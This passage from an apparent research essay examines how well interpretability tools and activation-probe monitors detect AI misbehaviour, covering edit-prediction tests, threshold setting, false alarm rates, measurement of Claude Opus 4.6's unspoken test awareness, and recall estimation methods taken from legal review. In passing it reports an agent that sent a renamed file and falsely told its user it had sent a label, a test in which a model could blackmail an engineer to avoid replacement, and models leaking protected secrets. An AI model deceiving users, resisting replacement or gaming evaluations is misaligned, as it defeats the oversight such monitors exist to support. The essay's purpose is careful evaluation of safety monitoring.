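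A second AI agent, the predictor, reads the transcript and a claim and estimates the probability that the claim is true. The baseline predictor sees nothing else. Each of the others can call one of three tools up to five times. All three tools had helped in earlier auditing games. The first, an activation oracle, is a model trained to answer questions about activations, and the predictor chooses the question and the stretch of transcript. The NLA returns a description at each of up to 32 positions per call. The SAE returns the 15 most active features at each position, with their descriptions. Predictors may not edit the prompt or change the activations, because that would be running the experiment or something close to it.

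These are the AUROCs on 1,294 claims about Gemma, for predictors from three companies.

| What the predictor has | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No predictor did better with a tool than with the transcript alone, and the NLA and the SAE made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The result was the same for the second main target model, Qwen3-8B. It also held when the team allowed more tool calls or more positions, removed the filters on which claims to include, or had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the prompts and settings for each tool. Dislike of the tools or inexperience with them probably doesn't explain the result, since the team includes people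 who built the activation oracles and the NLAs.

Gemini's results suggest that a tool can be harmless to one reader and harmful to another. Karvonen and colleagues saw a related effect when they trained models to explain their own behaviour in words. The explanations helped weak models predict the results of edits but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. Uplift can differ between readers, so a team that replaces its auditing agent with a newer model should measure it again.

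### What the predictors were reading

The predictors did use the tools. The NLA changed Opus 4.8's answer on 16 percent of the true claims, whose edit had an effect, and 10 percent of the false claims, whose edit had none. More than four fifths of these changes were towards "no effect", so accuracy fell from 73 to 63 percent on the true claims and rose from 74 to 81 percent on the false ones.

With a different mix of claims, this result could have been mistaken for uplift. If only one edit in ten mattered, overall accuracy would rise from about 74 to 79 percent on the same figures, even though the predictor had become no better at telling the two kinds of edit apart.

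The NLA's texts usually mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. The texts that the predictor chose to read stated the cause for only three (0.6 percent) of 479 claims whose edit changed the behaviour. Searching every position in the transcripts raised the figure only to 1.2 percent, so poor choice of positions was not the problem.

A judge found at least one weaker hint in 47 percent of the true claims, but also in 30 percent of the false ones. On this set of claims, the hints alone gave an AUROC of 0.60 and the transcript alone gave 0.77. Adding the hints to the transcript raised the AUROC by 0.001.

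The NLA's texts helped the predictor in some cases and misled it in others. In one case, Gemma wrongly explained a piece of decompiled code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation, and the predictor had to estimate whether Gemma would give the same explanation if the snippet appeared alone. It first put the probability at 0.25. The NLA's texts repeated the idea of preventing optimisation at every position and never mentioned decompiling, which suggested a memorised association. The predictor raised its estimate to 0.72, and Gemma did give the same explanation.

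In another case, a user asked, without naming a channel, about the goals that streamers set on Twitch. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's texts at that point were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the NLA, the predictor had slightly favored the correct answer.

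### Why auditing games give a different answer

Karvonen and colleagues think that narrow training leaves traces that are unusually easy to read. In one game, a model has learned to conceal a secret word. An auditor can find the word by reading the concepts active just before the model answers and picking out any that appear nowhere in the conversation. This strategy can't work for the Gemma error because its cause, the word "max", appears in the text among hundreds of other words. The auditor has to know that "max" matters, and the tools did not show this.

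Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, provide good evidence for this explanation. They took models trained with secret words, subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's on the same prompts, and gave the difference to a natural language autoencoder (NLA). For most of the models, the NLA's text contained the secret word. The secret was easiest to read at positions before the user's prompt, where the activations are the same whatever the user asks. On a harder task, detecting models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training, NLAs beat a baseline without access to the models' internals but not the best existing methods for comparing two models.

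The two kinds of test also require different knowledge. Winning the auditing game requires an agent to name a concept that the model represents, which is close to an encoding claim, while predicting an edit requires it to know what caused what. An NLA is trained to describe the content of one activation, so it is not very surprising that it does better at the auditing game. Karvonen and colleagues leave open whether activations lack the causal information or current tools fail to extract it. If activations lack it, researchers would have to examine the model's weights or circuits.

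CHIVE also had less room for improvement, because its predictors started with an AUROC of about 0.8, while the auditing agent started below 3 percent. Nobody knows how much higher a perfect reader of the activations could score, because some edits may be impossible to predict without running them. If the limit is 0.83, none of these tools could have improved the predictions much.

The most serious objection is that predicting an edit's effect is only a proxy. Anyone who can query the model can run the edit and see the result without an interpretability tool. Auditors want explanations for questions they can't settle this way, such as whether a model behaved well because it privately suspected it was being tested. Karvonen and colleagues accept this, but reply that every test with a known answer has the same weakness, and that if a tool fails when its output can be checked, it deserves less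 trust when its output can't be.

That reply is convincing for questions about causes. Lindsey writes that investigations of real misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" or on which factors in the context drove its decision. CHIVE tests the second of these. The reply is less relevant to the first, because an NLA could correctly report that a model suspected a test without helping anyone predict whether the suspicion changed its answer.

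Another possible defence is that NLAs are meant to suggest hypotheses, whereas CHIVE supplies one. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues used published cases in which an NLA had suggested a cause. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models, whose training data ended before the NLA paper appeared, and asked each model for five guesses at the cause, ten times per case. For the arithmetic problem with the rigged tool, both models guessed the reported cause first every time. For the answers in Russian, Opus 4.1 guessed the faulty training data first in nine of ten tries, and Opus 4.5 included it in its first three guesses in six of ten.

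The people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have made the guessing easier. But asking a model to guess takes almost no effort, so a lead from an NLA should have to be better than a guess. Guessing can't replace the NLA when the auditor doesn't yet know there is a behaviour to explain, such as when scanning thousands of transcripts for something odd.

### What the input already shows

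*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examines whether tools that turn activations into text convey privileged information, meaning information about the model that an outsider could not get from the text the model read and wrote.

A common set of tests for tools that read a model's activations asks for facts about something mentioned in the input. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* reports that a language model given only the input text matched or beat these tools on the tests. Success on such a test therefore can't show that a tool reveals anything about the model whose activations it reads. If the input mentions the Eiffel Tower and the question is which country it is in, the tool needs to recover only the words "Eiffel Tower" from the activation. The tool is itself a language model, so it can supply "France" from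 its own knowledge.

The researchers propose a second control for this, in which a separate model tries to reconstruct the input text from the activation and a language model answers the question from the reconstruction. If that works as well as the tool, the tool may be doing the same thing. This is a plausible concern for NLAs, because Bazzani and Mossing found that the last 12 tokens of a passage were enough to rebuild most of an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full input would probably do well on all five tests they used to track NLA training, so those tests can compare NLAs with each other but can't show that an NLA is needed.

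Models with implanted secrets are better suited to this question because the secret appears nowhere in the input. An auditor who finds it through an NLA must have got it from the model. Implanting a secret makes a model a good test of privileged information, though it also makes the model a poor guide to natural behaviour.

A model might also have privileged information about itself. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims about how edits would change its own behaviour, then tested it on a task the training had not covered. In this task, a user gives an opinion and asks whether the writer of a post behaved badly, and the model predicts whether its verdict would change without the opinion. Before training, it always answered yes. Afterwards, it detected 82 percent of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict, with a false positive rate of 9 percent. Opus 4.8,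 given the same transcripts but no special training, detected 67 percent, with a false positive rate of 12 percent.

To test whether Qwen had learned to introspect, Karvonen and colleagues trained it and a Llama model of similar size on equal amounts of data about themselves and about each other. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model predicted it. The training seems to have taught them how a particular model tends to behave, which another model can learn just as well. Earlier studies of narrower tasks disagree about whether models have any advantage in predicting themselves, and the researchers suggest that one might appear with more data.

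### Neurons, keywords and trained classifiers

For an automatic monitor, the reader is software, and the baseline is any other method that could flag the same text. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested single neurons as detectors of harmful text. They used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons based on the passages that made each one fire, an automatic description of it, and its contribution to the model's output. Choosing neurons this way needs no further training or labelled examples.

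The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. If a report gave only one of these comparisons, its choice would determine whether the neurons looked like a success or a failure. Which comparison matters depends on whether a team has labelled examples or a trained classifier. For a new kind of misuse with no labelled examples, the neurons may be the best detector available. A team that already runs a trained classifier would gain nothing by switching to the neurons, though they might catch some harmful texts that the classifier misses.

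## Setting the threshold at which a reading counts as a finding

A neuron or a probe used as a detector gives each text a score. To act on the scores, a team has to choose a threshold and treat everything above it as a finding. The threshold determines how many bad cases the team misses and how many false alarms its reviewers have to read, neither of which AUROC measures.

### A hundred bad transcripts in a million

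Suppose a company runs a monitor on 1,000,000 transcripts, 100 of which are bad. The monitor has a recall of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent. It raises 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so its precision is 0.9 percent. A reviewer who reads 50 transcripts a day would need about 200 days to check the alarms and would find a bad transcript roughly every other day.

| False positive rate | False alarms | Precision | Good transcripts needed to confirm the rate |
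|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 47% | 30,000 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 90% | 300,000 |

The last column shows how many good transcripts the company would have to test, with no false alarms, to be 95 percent confident that the false alarm rate is no higher than stated. A precision of 47 percent is probably fine for human review. But to support that figure, the company needs 30,000 test transcripts, and somebody has to be sure that they are all good.

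AUROC can be high despite many false positives when the target is rare. It also averages over every threshold, including those nobody would use. Suppose Monitor X ranks 90 percent of the bad transcripts above every good one and ranks the rest at random among the good ones. Monitor Y ranks every bad transcript above 95 percent of the good ones and below the other 5 percent. Both have an AUROC of 0.95, but at a false positive rate of 1 percent, X catches 90 percent of the bad transcripts and Y catches none.

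### What each error costs

If a team can say what its errors cost, it can calculate the threshold. Let p be the probability that a transcript is bad, F the cost of a false alarm, and M the cost of a miss, meaning the harm that an alarm would have prevented. Flagging the transcript costs (1 − p) × F on average, and leaving it costs p × M. Flagging is cheaper when

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss does as much harm as 50 false alarms, the team should flag anything with a probability above 1/51, or about 2 percent. In the example above, only 0.9 percent of the alarms at a false positive rate of 1 percent are real, so reading all of them is worthwhile only if a miss does more harm than 111 false alarms.

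The rule requires calibrated probabilities: of the transcripts given a probability of 2 percent, about 2 percent should really be bad. The raw output of a probe is rarely calibrated for actual use, partly because researchers often train probes on equal numbers of good and bad examples. A score of 0.99 from such a probe means odds of 99 to 1 in a world where half of all transcripts are bad. If only one in 10,000 is bad, the odds become 99 to 9,999, and the probability is about 1 percent. (Even this correction assumes that good and bad transcripts each look the same in use as they did in training.)

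Some teams choose a threshold that flags only as many readings as their reviewers have time to check. Anthropic's pipeline for Mythos Preview used the 99th percentile, so it would flag 10,000 transcripts in a million whether 100 of them were bad or none were. The number of flagged transcripts is therefore not evidence about the model.

### Search systems that did best by returning nothing

Search researchers ran into these problems in TREC's filtering track. In *The TREC-8 Filtering Track Final Report*, Hull and Robertson describe a test in which systems followed 50 topics through about 210,000 *Financial Times* articles. For each topic, a system had to accept or reject every article as it arrived, so it could not rank them. One scoring scheme gave 3 points for each relevant article accepted and subtracted 2 for each irrelevant one, while a milder scheme subtracted only 1. To maximize its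 expected score, a system should accept an article if its probability of being relevant is above 2 / (2 + 3), or 40 percent, under the stricter scheme, and above 25 percent under the milder one.

A system that accepted nothing would score zero. Under the stricter scheme, none of the systems that had to learn from feedback as they went scored above zero over the whole period.

One run from the University of Iowa accepted about 175 articles, 57 of them relevant. A run from the company Claritech accepted about 500, 180 of them relevant. Claritech's run had higher precision (36 percent against 32 percent) and three times the recall, yet it lost about 100 points and Iowa's lost about 65. Both runs were below the break-even precision of 40 percent, so each additional article lowered the score on average. Similarly, if a safety monitor's typical alarm does more harm than good, catching more problems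 can leave the team worse off unless the monitor's precision improves.

Robertson helped run the track and also built a system for it. In *Threshold setting and performance optimization in adaptive filtering*, Robertson (2002) explains that a threshold set for one topic cannot simply be reused for another, because the scale of the scores depends on the words in the query and their weights. The system therefore had to set a threshold for each topic and reset it whenever the query changed. Activations of different features are not directly comparable either, so a team that monitors 100 features needs 100 thresholds, each with its own evidence.

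The threshold also has to suit the measure of success. On one set of topics, a version of Robertson's system tuned for a utility score averaged 10.75 points per topic on that score, while a version tuned to return about 50 documents per topic, as many of them relevant as possible, averaged −6.32. Robertson and Soboroff conclude more generally in *The TREC 2002 Filtering Track Report* that a good ranking method tends to do well on any measure, but a good classifier has to fit the measure being used.

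Users notice quickly when a threshold is too low, because they receive too many irrelevant documents. When it is too high they receive nothing, and they can't tell whether the system is missing relevant documents or there were none to find. Robertson therefore started with a low threshold and raised it a step for each relevant document found. The last steps were estimated probabilities of 10, 15, 23 and 33 percent, with 33 percent being the threshold derived from the utility score. A team with a new monitor could do the same, reading more alarms than the cost rule justifies for the first few weeks to learn what the scores mean.

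By 2002 most of the learning systems scored better than a policy of accepting nothing, although they started with only three relevant examples per topic. Whenever they accepted a document that NIST's assessors had already judged, they immediately received the judgment. A safety monitor may not get such quick feedback, because somebody has to investigate each alarm to find out whether it was correct.

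### Probes under a limit on false alarms

Reporting a monitor's recall at a fixed, low false positive rate is more informative. Several recent studies of activation probes do this.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to recognise conversations in which the model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan et al., 2026) looked for AI agents that mislead their users about what they have done. In one task, an agent could not forward a return label, so it wrote a text file with the same name, sent that, and told the user it had sent the printable label. The researchers trained probes to detect false claims from the activations of a separate model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it read the transcripts.

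In Raghav's *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), one agent repeatedly asks another for a secret that the second has orders to protect, such as a password-like token. A probe reads the second agent's activations just before each of its outputs to predict whether it is about to give in. Gao's *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tested a probe on agents in AgentDojo, a benchmark for tool-using agents.

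| Monitor | AUROC | Limit on false alarms | Bad cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues | above 0.95 on development data | 1% of low-stakes conversations | 43% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.979 | 1% of neutral turns | 19% |
| | | 2% of neutral turns | 57% |
| | | 5% of neutral turns | 100% |
| Raghav | 0.98 | 5% of benign calls to the model | 82% |
| Gao | 0.922 | 5% | 0% |

Much like Monitor Y, the probe with the nearly perfect AUROC of 0.979 caught only seven of 37 dishonest runs at the strictest limit. Gao's probe caught none of 38 bad cases. Gao had decided in advance to require at least 40 bad cases and so labels the result insufficiently supported, but catching none of 38 still makes a recall above about 8 percent unlikely at the probe's threshold.

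McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither their probes nor most of the language models they tested against them could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. The best language model caught 55 percent at the same limit on false alarms. Probes are still attractive because they reuse activations the model has already computed, and they need about a millionth as much computation as language-model monitors of similar accuracy. That makes them a plausible first filter, with a slower method checking what they flag.

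Suppose we apply a second check to the 10,089 alarms from the million transcripts, and it has the same error rates as the first but its errors are unrelated. It would keep 81 of the true alarms and about 100 of the false ones, raising precision from 0.9 to 45 percent. In practice, the same misleading text may cause errors in both stages. Raghav found that adding a text check did not solve the problem of false alarms.

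### More text, more false alarms

The limits in the table apply to different units. Zhang and colleagues measured false alarms per turn but recall per run, and runs in their benchmark average 16 turns. If each turn has an independent chance e of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in n turns is

1 − (1 − e)^n

If errors are independent, a false positive rate of 1 percent per turn gives a 15 percent chance of at least one false positive in a 16-turn run, and a rate of 5 percent gives a 56 percent chance. Errors within a run are probably correlated, which would make the real figures lower. Even so, the threshold that caught every dishonest run could also have flagged a large share of the honest ones.

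Raghav measured this effect in test episodes where nobody asked for the secret. The probe flagged only 16 of 433 calls (3.7 percent), but those calls were spread over 12 of the 19 episodes, so an operator who halted the agent at every alarm would have stopped most of its harmless work. Only 31 of 129 alarms came on a call that leaked the secret. The probe also flagged disclosures that the rules allowed, so it seems to predict disclosure more than rule-breaking.

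Very long inputs make the problem worse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers set each threshold on short prompts, then tested it on inputs that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. One probe built around the highest-scoring tokens had a false positive rate of 1 percent on short prompts and 82 percent on long ones, because a long text has more chances to produce a high score. A probe that averaged over all tokens missed 14 percent of short attacks and 99 percent of long ones, because the surrounding code outweighs a brief harmful request in the average.

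The selected probe averages its scores over a sliding window of ten tokens and takes the highest average. Its false positive rate was near 1 percent on both short and long ordinary traffic, and it missed 9 percent of short attacks and 3 percent of long ones. But it missed 42 percent of attacks that another AI had worked into innocent-looking stories. Its recall varies too much across kinds of attack for a single figure to describe it, and an attacker can choose the kind it misses most often.

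Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of error rates, with a weight of 50 on false positives in ordinary traffic and 5 on missed attacks. Because the weights apply to rates, how much a single miss counts relative to a false alarm depends on how common attacks are. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, a miss adds as much to the sum as 1,000 false alarms, and minimising the sum means flagging any prompt with more than about a 0.1 percent probability of being an attack. Readers could dispute this choice more easily if the paper included the weight per error and the assumed base rate.

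Even a smaller change in the data can make a threshold unreliable. Gao set thresholds to give false alarms on 10 percent of harmless cases, but on the test data they gave false alarms on 18.7 to 20 percent. Another benchmark had only 23 independent harmless cases for setting the threshold. Even if none of them caused a false alarm, the true rate could be as high as 12 percent at 95 percent confidence. Gao's procedure therefore set no threshold, and Gao did not report its false positive rate of zero as a success. Probes can also become outdated as a model trains, so a developer has to repeat these measurements for each new version.

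### Did Claude Opus 4.6 suspect a test?

Using NLA texts to count how many transcripts show a particular thought also requires a threshold. Anthropic has published such a count for cases where Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but did not say so. The count matters because good behaviour in a safety test is weaker evidence about behaviour elsewhere if the model knew it was being tested.

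Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, leaving out tool calls, and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. An AI grader read each description and decided whether it showed awareness of a test. If any one of the 50 did, the whole transcript counted as aware. (Describing every token would be impractical, since the NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation.)

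In the best-known results, from Anthropic's summary of the research, the method found awareness on 26 percent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark. It found awareness 16 percent of the time in a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, although the model never voiced suspicion there. On real Claude.ai conversations, the figure was below 1 percent. In the paper, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that measured awareness was above 5 percent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and that the model never voiced suspicion in seven of those 10.

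Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers varied things that ought to change its suspicions and checked whether the measurements followed.

| Manipulation | Result |
|---|---|
| Compare tests with real use | Awareness was low in real use and higher on many of the tests |
| Push the activations towards or away from a direction linked to being tested | Awareness rose or fell as expected on all six evaluations |
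| Rewrite test prompts to look more realistic | Awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations, though several differences were within the noise |

These results are good evidence that the measurement responds to something connected with testing, but weaker evidence about what the model believes. For the second manipulation, the researchers took activations on a prompt stating that the model was being tested and subtracted activations on an ordinary prompt. Adding the resulting direction adds the concept of testing to the activations, which should make an NLA mention testing whatever the model believes. The rewritten prompts are open to Šekrst and Geld's objection that the activations may reflect only how artificial a prompt looks.

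The grader has a similar difficulty. It counted the description "Consistent with swebench task format" as aware, but not one about analysing code from the Django software project. The first description is good evidence that the model recognised the benchmark, but much less direct evidence that the model thought somebody was evaluating it. A programmer can likewise recognise the style of an exam question without believing that they are sitting an exam.

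### Fifty chances to be wrong

Two of the researchers graded 186 NLA texts by hand and agreed with the AI grader on 97 percent. That is high agreement for a single text, but a transcript has 50 chances to produce a false alarm. If errors are independent and the error rate is 0.1 percent per token, the chance of at least one false alarm in a transcript is 1 − 0.999^50, or 4.9 percent. At an error rate of 1 percent, which 97 percent agreement does not rule out, the chance is 39 percent. Even perfect agreement on 186 texts could not have shown that the error rate was as low as 0.1 percent.

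Transcripts of real use provide better evidence. The method flagged two of 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the NLA had apparently picked up their subject rather than a suspicion that the conversation was itself a test. This suggests that false alarms cluster in certain kinds of transcript rather than spreading evenly over tokens.

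Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat this 4 percent as an approximate noise floor. With two false alarms in 50 transcripts, the 95 percent interval for the true rate runs from about 1 to 13 percent. So an evaluation that counts towards their ten with measured awareness of 6 or 8 percent may not be above the noise. The 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified is well above it, provided that false alarms are about as common on benchmark problems as in ordinary coding. If 4 percent of 500 coding transcripts were false alarms, the interval would narrow to about 3 to 6 percent.

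The researchers count a transcript as aware if any one token in 50 reads as aware, a rule they call "arbitrary". Requiring two aware tokens would cut the false positive rate from 4.9 to about 0.1 percent, if errors are independent and occur on 0.1 percent of tokens. It would also lower recall from 92 to 72 percent, if 5 percent of the tokens in an aware transcript show the awareness. The false positive rate would fall less if errors cluster, since a conversation about evaluations could easily produce two false readings.

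### What an observed 26 percent could mean

The share of transcripts that a method flags is not the share that are really aware. Some of the flagged transcripts are false alarms, and the method also misses some aware ones. If t is the true share,

observed share = recall × t + false positive rate × (1 − t)

Solving for t gives

t = (observed share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

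If the false positive rate is 4 percent and recall is 60 percent, an observed 26 percent implies a true share of 0.22 / 0.56, or 39 percent. If recall is 90 percent, the true share is 0.22 / 0.86, or 26 percent, because the false positives and missed cases happen to cancel out. The table also covers a lower recall and both ends of the interval for the false positive rate.

| False positive rate | Recall 30% | Recall 60% | Recall 90% |
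|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 86% | 42% | 28% |
| 4% | 85% | 39% | 26% |
| 13% | 76% | 28% | 17% |

Nobody has measured the recall. It depends partly on the share of a response's tokens at which the awareness is readable. If that share is 1 percent, a random sample of 50 tokens will include at least one such token only 39 percent of the time. For recall to reach 90 percent, the share would have to be about 4.5 percent.

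One result suggests that recall can be low. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid replacement, the model voiced suspicion of being tested in more transcripts than the NLA method flagged. The stated suspicion took up only a small part of responses that ran to thousands of tokens, so sampling could miss it. But sampling doesn't fully explain the gap, because the NLA's descriptions showed no awareness of being tested even at tokens next to the statement.

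Transcripts like these could give a first estimate of recall. A team could collect several hundred in which the model says it suspects a test, run the method on them, and count how many it flags. The estimate would be useful, though it might be too high because unspoken suspicions may be harder to detect. The team could also ask the model afterwards whether a transcript came from an evaluation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer the NLA to asking because the model might work out the answer only when asked, or answer dishonestly. Asking would still be useful as a second measurement because its weaknesses differ from the NLA's.

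Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that their measure isn't calibrated and recommend using it only to compare evaluations or conditions. Even a comparison requires similar error rates on both sides. That is plausible for a prompt and its more realistic version, but less so for two evaluations whose responses differ greatly in length, because 50 tokens cover much more of a short response than of a long one.

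The published evidence therefore supports the claims that Opus 4.6 represented something about testing more often than it said so, and that more realistic prompts probably reduced this, but not the claim that on 26 percent of the problems the model knew it was being tested. The observed 26 percent is compatible with a true share of either 17 or 86 percent. If a safety case had to discount test results according to how often the model suspected a test, those two shares would lead to very different discounts.

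## Estimating how much was missed

A clean audit report has the same weakness as the count of test-aware transcripts. Its value depends on the method's recall, which depends on cases nobody has seen. Lawyers have worked on this problem for decades, after an experiment showed how badly they could misjudge recall.

### Lawyers who found a fifth of the documents

*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) tested STAIRS, IBM's full-text search program, on almost 40,000 documents that a large company was using to defend a lawsuit. Two of the company's lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals ran the searches. The lawyers said they needed at least 75 percent of the relevant documents. They could ask for as many new searches as they liked, and work on a request ended only when a lawyer stated in writing that the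 results were good enough.

Blair and Maron measured recall for 40 of the requests, and the average was 20 percent. For most requests, fewer than 2 percent of the documents were relevant, so a random sample of the whole collection would have had to be enormous. The researchers instead sampled the parts where they expected to find missed documents, and had the lawyers judge the sampled documents without knowing where they came from. The 20 percent is an upper limit, because any relevant documents elsewhere would lower it. The work took six months and cost almost half a million dollars.

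The lawyers knew the case well, but they saw only the documents their searches returned. Of those, 79 percent were relevant, but that figure doesn't measure how many relevant documents the searches missed. The paralegals had searched for the word "accident", while people who might be to blame had written about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". Documents about a device called "trap correction" also called it the "wire warp", the "shunt correction system", the "Roman circle method" and the "air truck". Blair and Maron spent a 40-hour week tracing the names for that one device and stopped only because they ran out of time.

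Earlier tests of full-text search had gone well, but they used collections of only a few hundred documents. In a large collection, a single word can return 10,000 documents, so the searcher adds a second word to narrow the results. If 70 percent of the relevant documents contain one word and 60 percent contain the other, only about 42 percent contain both, assuming the words occur independently. High recall in a small collection is therefore weak evidence of high recall in a large one.

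Blair (1996), in *STAIRS Redux*, wrote that IBM had claimed a recall of 80 to 90 percent based on its own studies. The defence had also convinced the other side that it had better control of the documents, which helped bring about a settlement. Gerard Salton, a leading search researcher, objected that the recall Blair and Maron found was typical of working systems and even rather good. If Salton was right, STAIRS was no worse than its competitors, but the lawyers' confidence was still misplaced.

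### Sampling what the search left behind

The most direct way to estimate recall is to draw documents at random from the whole collection, have an expert pick out the relevant ones, and count how many of those the search found. If it found 300 out of 400, recall is probably between 70 and 79 percent, according to Dimm's *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing*. Getting 400 relevant documents is difficult. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021) calculate in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* that a margin of error of 5 percentage points requires about 385 relevant documents, which means reading about 38,500 documents if 1 percent are relevant.

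The elusion test takes less reading. Elusion is the share of unflagged documents that are relevant, and a reviewer estimates it by reading a random sample of the unflagged documents. If elusion were 0.1 percent, the chance of finding no relevant documents in a sample of n would be 0.999^n, which drops below 5 percent at n = 2,995. So a reviewer who reads 2,995 documents and finds none relevant can say with 95 percent confidence that elusion is below 0.1 percent.

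That result is weaker than it sounds, because if 1 percent of a collection is relevant, a search that found nothing would have an elusion of only 1 percent. The problem is worse for rarer targets. If an audit of the earlier million transcripts, 100 of them bad, flags 10,000 and finds 20 of the bad ones among them, its recall is 20 percent, the same as the lawyers'. The other 80 are among the 990,000 unflagged transcripts, so elusion is 0.008 percent, and a random sample of 2,995 would miss all of them nearly four times in five. The team could then correctly report an elusion below 0.1 percent. But that limit allows for up to 990 missed cases against 20 found, or a recall of 2 percent. To show a recall of at least 80 percent, the team would have to read about 390,000 of the unflagged transcripts and find no bad ones.

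### Documents that somebody read and rejected

An elusion test can also sample from the wrong place. Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, discusses a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, in which 24 reviewers worked through 45,004 documents with a program that learned from their decisions. The standard elusion check found no relevant documents in the unread pile and so reported a recall of 100 percent. An expert then judged a random sample of 1,000 documents from the whole collection, and the review turned out to have found 64 percent of the relevant ones. (The sample contained only 73 relevant documents, so that figure could be off by about 11 points either way.)

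Reviewers had read the missing documents and wrongly marked them irrelevant, and the program had learned from those mistakes. The check could not find these documents because it covered only those that nobody had read. Even across all the documents the review set aside, Redgrave LLP puts elusion at 3 percent, so a team that reported only elusion would have made a recall of 64 percent look excellent.

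The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois had already ordered a better check in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018). An expert judges 500 documents marked relevant, 500 marked irrelevant and 2,000 that were never read, without knowing which group each document came from. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, published by ACEDS, an association of specialists in legal search, works through an invented case with the same sample sizes.

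| | Marked relevant | Marked irrelevant | Never read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Sampled | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Relevant in the sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated relevant documents | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

Estimated recall is 225,000 / 605,000, or 37 percent. If only the unread documents had been sampled, the estimate would have been 250,000 / 330,000, or 76 percent. ACEDS reports that courts in two later cases, one against Uber and one about insulin prices, rejected plans to validate a review with an elusion sample alone.

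An AI audit can have the same three groups: transcripts a monitor flagged and a grader confirmed, transcripts the grader read and cleared, and transcripts nobody read. A team that samples only the last group will miss the grader's mistakes.

Under the Illinois order, a recall of 70 to 80 percent is consistent with an adequate review but doesn't prove it, because the importance of the missed documents also matters. The expert's judgments are also fallible. In the Redgrave study, the expert changed ten verdicts from irrelevant to relevant after reading an AI's reasoning. Either the expert had originally missed at least 12 percent of the relevant documents, or the AI had persuaded the expert to make wrong changes. Cameron points out that there was no second expert to decide which.

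### Why stopping at a good estimate is misleading

Most searches have no natural end. In a common kind of legal review, a program ranks the unread documents, people read the top of the list, and the program learns from their decisions and ranks the rest again. Reviewers often stop when relevant documents become scarce, such as after 50 or 200 irrelevant ones in a row. But they may be scarce only because this search method has found all it can. *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an audit by an AI that ended in round nine, the first round without any findings. The paper recommends two clean rounds in a row, because the AI auditor's results vary from run to run. A second round can catch faults missed by chance, but an auditor that cannot recognise a fault will miss it in every round.

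A team could instead stop when its estimated recall reaches a target. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, show why this common practice gives a biased result. Suppose an expert draws ten relevant documents at random before the search begins and keeps them secret from the searchers. With a target of 80 percent, the team checks after every batch and stops as soon as the search has found eight of the ten.

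The estimate moves above and below the true recall as the search goes on, so a team that stops at the first good reading tends to stop when the estimate is too high. If the team stops as soon as the search has found eight of ten randomly chosen relevant documents in a large collection, it will on average have found 8/11 of all relevant documents, or 73 percent. The true recall will be below 80 percent about two times in three.

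Repeated testing biases the result even when each check uses a new sample. Some teams run an elusion test, resume the search if the sample contains a relevant document, and then test again. Each test gives a poor search another chance to pass by luck. Dimm adds that the strict version, which passes only if the sample contains nothing relevant, also fails many good searches. When set up to reject recall below 70 percent, it fails a search with a true recall of 90 percent about seven times in ten. Marking one doubtful document irrelevant can also change a fail to a pass.

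### The quantile rule

Lewis and colleagues avoid the bias by calculating in advance how many of the secret documents the search must find. They treat a recall level as a position in the order in which the search finds relevant documents. If a completed search would find 1,000 relevant documents, it reaches 80 percent recall at the 800th. The secret documents are scattered at random through that order, so the researchers can calculate the probability that any given number of them fall before the 800th.

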